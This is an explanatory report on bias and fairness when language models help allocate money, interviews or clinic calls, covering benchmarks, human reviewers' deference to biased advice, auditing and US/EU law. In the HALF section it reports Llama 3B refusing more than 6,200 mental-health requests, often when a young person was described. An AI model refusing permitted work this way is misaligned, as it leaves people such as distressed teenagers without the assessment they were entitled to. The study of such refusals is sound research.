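As in other audits, the order of the candidates also affected the results. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect.

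### Whose fault the need is

The models in FairFund-Bench responded much more strongly to why a person needed money than to who the person was. Each situation has five versions. For example, when someone can't pay rent because their car no longer works, the cause is either not given, an accident, an engine fault they ignored, drunk driving, or drunk driving followed by counselling.

On average, requests with an outside cause received $469 more than requests caused by the person's own choice. Requests caused by choice received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. People with a stigmatised cause who were trying to change received $795 more than those who weren't, but Grok 4.20's difference of $3,508 raises that average. The average for the other 13 models is about $590.

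Lukk describes the effect of cause as roughly ten times that of identity, but the ratio depends on the comparison. The three amounts are 13 to 22 times the race gap in the transparent test and four to seven times the gap in the disguised one. The rankings showed the same pattern, with each of the three differences moving a request by more than one place out of five.

The instructions can strengthen this effect. In a smaller set of disguised bundles, the median gap between outside causes and personal choices was $165. The gap rose to $280 when models were told to consider "who would benefit most from receiving the funds", and to $381 when they were asked "who is most deserving of support".

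Surveys in Western countries find that people judge claims for welfare in a similar way, but that is not a good reason for a model to do so. The appeals contain little evidence that money does more lasting good for a person in treatment than for one who is still drinking, a prediction that someone might use to justify favouring the person in treatment. Lukk is strongly concerned that models penalise people for stigmatised needs.

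At the clinic, a note might record that a patient drinks and has missed three appointments. A model that treats this as the patient's fault could rank them low for a call, even if a call would help them. If such remarks are more common in one group's notes, that group will get fewer calls, and a test that changes only names will not detect this difference.

### Different ideas of a fair division

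Researchers who test for bias usually assume that similar people should receive similar treatment. Others study which allocations models select as fair when people want different things. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates the main ideas with two people and three items. Suppose Ana values a stove at 45 points, a lamp at 20 and a blanket at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

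| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | Lamp | 45 | 40 | Envy-freeness |
| Blanket | Stove | 35 | 35 | Equitability |
| Stove | Lamp and blanket | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Stove and blanket | Lamp | 80 | 40 | Highest total value |

A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. In the first row, Ana values Ben's lamp at only 20 and Ben values Ana's stove at only 35, so neither wants to swap. A division is equitable if everyone values their own share equally, as in the second row. That division isn't envy-free, because Ana would rather have the stove. Maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

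The first two rows each leave an item unused. No way of giving out all three items is envy-free, so Ana and Ben have to accept either waste or envy.

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten problems of this kind, some of which also included money to divide, and compared their answers with people's answers from an earlier experiment. People often chose equal outcomes, but the models rarely did. In one problem with a single perfectly equal division, 33% of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B never did. The models more often chose envy-free divisions or ones with a high total value.

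But changing the task reversed this result for two of the models. When the models chose from a list of four or five divisions instead of creating their own, GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem tested, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still picked it less than 2% of the time.

One explanation is that equal divisions are hard to find. The models tended to hand out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, which seldom leads to an equal result. Someone who saw only the divisions GPT-4o created would conclude that it gave little weight to equality, when it may just have failed to find an equal division.

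*Fair Like Us?*, by Hosseini, Khanna and four colleagues, gave newer models the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier experiment and compared the answers. Each person had imagined being one of four pirates who had divided ten pieces of treasure, and had judged their own share. The questions stated how much the pirate valued every item. Each division met one of the rules below but not a stronger one, so the researchers could see which rules mattered.

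| Rule | What it means for the pirate | People who judged it fair | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | No other share looks better | 81% | 100% |
| Proportionality | The share is worth at least a quarter of the whole treasure | 66% | 47% |
| Proportionality up to one item | One more item would bring the share up to a quarter | 48% | 0.7% |
| Maximin share | The share is worth at least as much as the pirate could guarantee by making four piles and taking the worst | 46% | 0.7% |
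| Envy-freeness up to one item | Removing one item from another share would end any envy of it | 39% | 4% |

People were divided about the weaker rules, while GPT-5.6-Terra almost always rejected them. Such strictness would be a problem at a clinic that can call only 20 of the 60 patients who need a call, because any list would leave 40 patients envying someone and so fail a test of envy-freeness.

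The form of the question also changed the answers. People judged 73% of divisions fair when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31% when asked whether they would keep their share or swap, with a decision to keep it counted as "fair". GPT-5.6-Terra's rate barely changed, from 30% to 26%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25% to 46%. These answers are not necessarily inconsistent, since a person can find a share acceptable and still want a better one. But because the two questions measure different things, using only one would give a misleading picture of how closely a model resembles people.

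The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on 1,190 of the human answers. Phi-4's agreement with people rose from 46% to 73%, but it had mostly learned which answer was more common. When it was given everyone's share and the question was whether its own was acceptable, it answered yes every time. Gemma 3 27B got worse overall, and its agreement on one version of the swap question fell from 70% to 16%. The researchers attribute these results to the small dataset and don't rule out fine-tuning in general. Even if fine-tuning succeeded, a model trained to give one answer couldn't represent both sides when people disagree.

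These experiments provide little evidence about discrimination, because the pirates had no race or gender and the model judged its own share. They are still relevant to allocation systems because a model's apparent standard of fairness can depend on whether it creates, chooses or reacts to a division.

### Weighting bias by harm

A clinic comparing models could also look for one overall score. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight models on 12 datasets and gave more weight to bias that could do more damage. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. If s is a model's fairness score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight, then

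HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw

Mekky and colleagues justify the weights by asking how hard a harm is to reverse, how vulnerable the people affected are and how quickly the harm occurs. A missed cancer diagnosis is worse than a slanted news summary on all three counts, and an average that weighted them equally would be hard to defend. These criteria don't support the exact ratio of 3:2:1, which Mekky and colleagues invite users to change.

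The weights also matter less than the published comparison suggests. Mekky and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scores 60.3 without weights, the second-best result, and only 47.5 with them. But for all eight models, the scores they label as unweighted match the scores on one dataset, BBQ, which tests for stereotypes in a chatbot's answers, rather than the averages of the 12 results. GPT-4.1's actual unweighted average is 48.6, which ranks it fifth with or without weights. Across the full ranking, adding the weights only swaps two pairs of adjacent models.

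The effect of weighting is small partly because half of the datasets are already in the most serious category. Weighting raises that category's share of the average from 50% to 67%. Choosing which datasets to include therefore also weights the average, but less visibly.

A bigger problem is that a model can get a high fairness score by performing almost equally badly for every group. On European human rights cases, Llama 3B got a fairness score of 0.78 and Claude 4 got 0.28, because Llama's performance differed less between groups. But Llama's accuracy score was about 15% and Claude's about 60%. A model that inaccurate would be no use to a court, and tripling the weight of its fairness score makes the overall score more misleading.

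The scores reflect refusals, a harm that other audits can miss. Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 requests in a mental health test, often when the text described a young person, and the missing answers lowered its score. Mekky and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety filters rather than demographic bias. It still seems right to count them, because the reason makes little difference to a teenager whose message gets no assessment.

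Harm weights could help a developer decide which biases to fix first. A clinic that plans to use a model only for medical tasks would learn more from the results on those tasks than from an average that includes film recommendations.

### Testing the clinic's own list

If a clinic uses a language model to help choose 20 patients to call, a bias test should give the model the same task. If the clinic's software scores notes one at a time, the test should too, since a model may behave differently when it compares patients. The test should also apply the 20-call limit and count who gets the calls, because groups with similar average scores can still differ at the top of the list.

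The test pool should be 200 of the clinic's old notes, with their usual mix of needs. Identical notes would produce ties, and very different ones might include few patients near the cut-off, where a small preference can change the result. As in the disguised test, the clinic can give a randomly chosen half of the notes names and pronouns from group a, and the other half those from group b. It leaves out notes where the change would make no medical sense, and the model then receives an ordinary set of patient notes.

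The clinic runs the test, swaps the two groups' names and runs it again. If names make no difference and the model is consistent, it will select the same 20 notes both times. A note that counted for group a in the first run counts for group b in the second, so each group gets 20 of the 40 calls, however uneven the first list was. If group a gets 23 and group b gets 17, either the names or random variation changed the lists. To find out which, the clinic can repeat the procedure with new random assignments, and then with two sets of names from the same group as a placebo.

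The test should use the prompt the clinic will use, including any description of its services and priorities, because details about an employer were enough to bring back bias in hiring tests. Changes in wording that alter the criterion, such as asking who is "most deserving", seem to matter more than paraphrases. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their hiring instructions and at first saw Black applicants' ratings drop by 0.32 points, but only because the groups had received different applications in that part of the test. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

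The clinic also needs to know how small a bias its test can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to their triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The clinic could likewise lower one group's scores enough that the group loses two calls, then run the test again. If the test misses that change, it could also miss a real bias of the same size.

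## Human reviewers, auditors and legal duties

After the clinic's software picks 20 patients, a nurse still has to approve the list. Hiring often works the same way. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Organisations often rely on human reviewers to catch a model's unfair recommendations. This works only if the reviewers are fairer than the model when they decide alone, and stay fairer after they see its advice.

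### Deciding with biased advice

In an early experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight invented calls to a crisis hotline. Each call described a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether he was Black or white, and whether the call summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

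Some participants decided alone, while others saw advice from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Using only 2,000 short example sentences, the researchers had trained one version to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("you should call for police help") or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

The table shows the odds of a police call for each group relative to the comparison group, where 1 means no difference.

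| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black against white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black against white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differ reliably from 1. A ratio of 1.54 would raise a 50% chance of a police call to 61%. Clinical training gave little protection against biased recommendations.

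Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own unbiased judgement. But the non-experts did not reliably follow an unbiased model's flags either, so useful warnings would not have helped them. The clinicians did better, giving some weight to the unbiased model's flags and none to the biased model's. The estimates are imprecise, though. With biased flags, the clinicians' ratio for Black men could be as high as 1.65, so flags may still cause some bias.

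In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied 1,526 hiring decisions made by 528 people. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which a participant chose him. Names and student or heritage groups signalled race.

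The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. Moderate bias meant favoring white candidates at the rate three real language models had, or reversing that preference. Severe bias meant recommending candidates of only one race. Participants picked three of the four qualified men, so they always took two of one race and one of the other. The study reports how often white men were the majority, which lets us calculate each man's chance of an interview. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

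| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white men | How often white men were the majority | Chance for each white man | Chance for each other man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 74% | 76% |
| Moderate bias for white men | 74% | 75% | 88% | 62% |
| Severe bias for white men | 100% | 90% | 95% | 55% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
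| Severe bias against white men | 0% | 9% | 55% | 95% |

Race made almost no difference to people's choices when they had no advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Newer models often favour minority candidates, and these results suggest that reviewers are no more likely to correct that preference than the older one.

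Two features of the design probably made people more likely to follow the recommendations. The four men were equally qualified, so following the advice never meant rejecting a better candidate. Each participant also saw only one set of severely biased recommendations, so nobody could notice a pattern, as a recruiter who uses the same tool for months might.

People who rated the recommendations as poor still followed some of them, so distrusting the advice helped only partly. The University of Washington also reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations. The drop is a trend at best, because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

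Professionals also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found that a classifier could not tell whether doctors' notes came from consultations with or without the chatbot's help. That is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But this result does not compare groups of patients, and a model could change a few borderline decisions without noticeably changing the notes.

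### What a reviewer needs to see

Giving reviewers more information about a model can make them worse at judging it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model to predict who would pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. They asked 83 people to judge eight candidates each with the model's help.

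One group of participants saw little more than the candidate's profile and the model's prediction. A second group also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The information was true, but none of it revealed the model's rule, and nobody worked it out. Participants with the fullest explanation agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Of the 28 participants who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups.

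The accuracy figure was especially misleading. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but most candidates pass, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. A nurse who sees only a high accuracy figure likewise can't tell whether the model does better than giving every case the most common answer.

Showing reviewers the model's bias directly might help more. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's possible ethnic bias. Their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias with the chart than when they decided alone.

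The recommendations were balanced by design, and a random number generator produced the bias figures on the charts. Adding the chart to the balanced advice improved fairness only marginally. The experiment suggests that balanced advice and a reminder about bias can help people who are biased themselves. It did not test whether a warning protects people from biased advice, which is what the clinic would need to know.

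Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters contact people who might suit a job. Recruiters can check a list of recommended candidates first or skip it and search the database. The study divides the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, so a ratio of 1 means that women and men were selected at equal rates.

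| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, overall | 0.85 |
| Their choices from the list | 0.79 |
| Their choices from searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how hard the job was to fill, so the small advantage of checking it may reflect the kinds of job involved. The ratio compares candidates with everyone in the database, including people unsuited to the job. Kaya also works for Jobindex. But the gap between the AI's choices and the recruiters' is large, and it appeared even though Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

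These recruiters could look beyond the recommendations, and the people they found that way were the most evenly balanced group. A nurse who can only approve or remove names from a list of 20 cannot do this, because she never sees the patients ranked below them. The clinic could also show her the next 20 patients, and have her choose from a sample of notes before she sees the model's ranking.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, treats human review as weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. It also recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to the model more for some groups than for others. A nurse who questions the model's choices for one group but accepts them for another could create a disparity that was not in the model's original list.

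### How many decisions an auditor can check

An organisation can also have an auditor check decisions after the model has made them. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a hospital with too few beds, using only copies of one small model, GPT-4o-mini. In one version, a single copy assessed patients, allocated beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, four copies assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the decisions.

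The patients in each pair had the same medical condition but differed in nationality, religion, body type or a similar characteristic. Arslan counted an outcome as biased if the two patients were treated differently. Dividing the work among agents made no clear difference to how often this happened (6.9% of pairs with one agent and 6.1% with nine). But the single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions for breaking any of five rules, including one against discrimination, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule.

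In the nine-agent version, 30.0% of biased outcomes went undetected. How many the auditors caught depended on how many cases they had time to review:

undetected share = 1 − (share reviewed) × (share of reviewed cases caught)

| | Enough capacity | One review per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Biased cases reviewed | 100% | 65.6% |
| Bias caught in reviewed cases | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Biased cases undetected | 18.4% | 43.8% |

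The overloaded auditors were about as accurate as before on the cases they reviewed, but they missed a third of the biased cases because they did not review them. Arslan then moved riskier cases to the front of the queue, meaning those that ended in denial or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected characteristic. With the same capacity, the auditors reviewed 91.7% of the biased cases. The undetected share fell to 20.8%, though this fall could be due to chance.

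The nine-agent version produced only 70 biased pairs, so these percentages are rough. Some of the pairs may not show bias, since models can give different answers to identical cases and Arslan had no identical pairs for comparison. The auditors were also copies of one small model. Human auditors get tired, so a heavy workload might impair their judgement more. Checking the stated reasons for protected characteristics would also have failed in the hiring tests described earlier, where models changed their decisions when a candidate's race changed but didn't mention race.

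A counterfactual test could order the review queue better, because it does not depend on the model's reasons. The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives each decision a bias score and puts the highest scores first for review. Reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% for a random selection. Finding half of them required reviewing 1% of decisions, compared with 32% when decisions were ordered by candidates' group.

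Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few reviews, which helps a team that can check only a few cases. After that, the remaining harmed candidates are much harder to find. An auditor should also check some decisions at random, since a bias that the score doesn't measure would not move a case to the front of the queue.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and user

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair. If the model's developer could do so, the clinic would have less to check.

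Different uses of a model can have conflicting fairness requirements. A bank may need to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor needs to know a patient's, so removing information about sex from the model for one use can harm the other. Fairness also depends on the population. A model with equal error rates among one hospital's patients may have unequal rates at another, and Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no non-trivial model can be fair for every population.

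Fairness does not compose, which means that two fair steps can add up to an unfair process. Suppose a clinic's patients need approval from both a model and a nurse. Working separately, each approves 50 of the 100 patients in each group. If they approve the same 50 people in group a but both approve only 25 in group b, group a gets twice as many places, although each step on its own satisfies demographic parity.

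Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived their overall argument mathematically. The argument rules out a guarantee of fairness in every use, but a developer can still reduce bias in many uses and test the common ones. Later evidence, such as DeepSeek-V3.1's opposite gender biases in hiring and triage, supports their caution about general claims.

Someone has to be responsible for fairness even if the developer cannot guarantee it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides this responsibility between providers, who make a model available, and deployers, who put it to use. In the clinic's case, the provider might be OpenAI, and the deployer might be the clinic or its software supplier.

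They would have providers study how their training choices affect later uses and disclose which organisations use their models. Without that disclosure, providers and deployers can blame each other, and nobody can see when a person meets the same bias at one employer after another. Deployers would disclose what they use the model for, which groups their users belong to and how the system personalises its answers. They would also test the system before and after launch, using both real and invented data, and both outside evaluators and their own staff.

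Raman and colleagues do not ask providers to remove all bias from their models. They note that researchers do not yet understand how bias in a pretrained model affects later uses, and that debiasing can remove useful abilities. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to find old clauses in property deeds that barred Black buyers.

Raman and colleagues' proposal fits the evidence that fine-tuning data and prompts can change a model's decisions, since deployers control both. Its weakness, as they accept, is that no one is obliged to act on the information. A clinic that uses a closed model may also find a bias it cannot fix.

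### The four-fifths rule

American regulators test the decisions themselves with the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978 and uses this ratio:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest group's selection rate)

An impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and other models score about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names removed, and counted scores at or above the median as selections. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates, so the impact ratio for Native Americans was 59.3/76.6 = 0.774. For Black candidates it was 65.9/76.6 = 0.860, which is above the threshold.

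All the researchers work for Eightfold, whose hiring tool scored best in the comparison, with a lowest ratio of 0.957 for race. They used Eightfold's data and trained the tool specifically for hiring. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.774, plus or minus 0.071, so its true ratio could be above 0.8. The median cut-off, which New York's draft rules also use, can miss gaps at the stricter cut-offs most employers use.

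The rule is even less reliable for short lists. If the clinic has 100 patients in each group and calls 11 from one and 9 from the other, the ratio is 0.82. With 12 and 8, it falls to 0.67. Yet a random draw of 20 names would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about 48% of the time. Under the federal guidelines, the rule is a rough guide that regulators can set aside when numbers are small. The clinic could add up its calls over several months before calculating the ratio.

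A low ratio also does not prove that an employer broke the law. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that applies to everyone can be illegal if it disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended that. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Challengers can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

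### Laws that apply to the decision

Lawmakers were still revising several of the following rules at the end of 2025, so some duties and dates may have changed since.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audit leaves out age and disability, although studies have found that aligned models penalise older and disabled candidates.

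The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance if its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer may therefore avoid an audit by saying that a recruiter weighs the score against other information. The recruiter's review is a weak safeguard, because Wilson and colleagues found that people who were free to ignore the recommendations mostly followed them.

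The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, among others, as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output.

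An early draft of the EU AI Act required training data to be free of errors and complete, but Raman and colleagues note that the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". They also point out that a deployer who substantially modifies a model can take on a provider's duties, which could affect a hospital that fine-tunes its own model. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.

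Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other services. Deployers would have to assess the system's impact, tell people when it contributed to a decision against them and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and critics were still pressing for changes.

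In the United States, by contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December, the Justice Department dropped such rules for organisations that receive its funding. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute by order. Rejected job applicants could therefore still sue, even if the government was unlikely to sue on their behalf.

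Rejected applicants may be able to sue the software company as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued Workday, saying that its screening software had helped employers reject him from more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling made it harder for suppliers to argue that only the employer is responsible, though it did not decide whether the software discriminated.

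### When a fairness intervention may be unlawful

In the United States, an employer that tries to correct a low impact ratio by treating the groups differently can itself be discriminating illegally. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score counts as such a test, an employer could not lawfully use a separate cut-off for each group to equalise selection rates or error rates. Federal law similarly forbids lenders to consider race or sex when deciding whether to give someone credit.

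Changing the results afterwards is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact lawsuit, and that fear of being sued was not enough.

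Interventions that apply the same rule to everyone carry less legal risk. An employer can remove names, drop a requirement that has little to do with the job, or choose a better outcome to predict. It can usually also record applicants' groups separately and use them only to check the results. Under strict conditions, the EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias.

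Methods that use group labels only during development are harder to classify. Counterfactual data augmentation and activation editing need those labels, but the finished model is meant to give the same answer regardless of a person's group. These methods are therefore easier to defend than separate cut-offs for each group, though a court might still ask why the developer made the change and whether it disadvantaged anyone.

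Using group membership only to break ties can still be unlawful. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let an individual man's circumstances override the preference. A model that always favours women in a tie looks more like the Bremen rule.

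The clinic has the same difficulty if it wants to give priority to patients from a group that has long had worse care. In the United States, a hospital that receives federal money may not discriminate by race, so a published rule that breaks ties by race could be challenged in court. The clinic could instead break ties by the obstacles patients face, such as a long journey, no car or a missed referral. This would probably reach many of the same patients, and it would also help people outside the group with the same obstacles.
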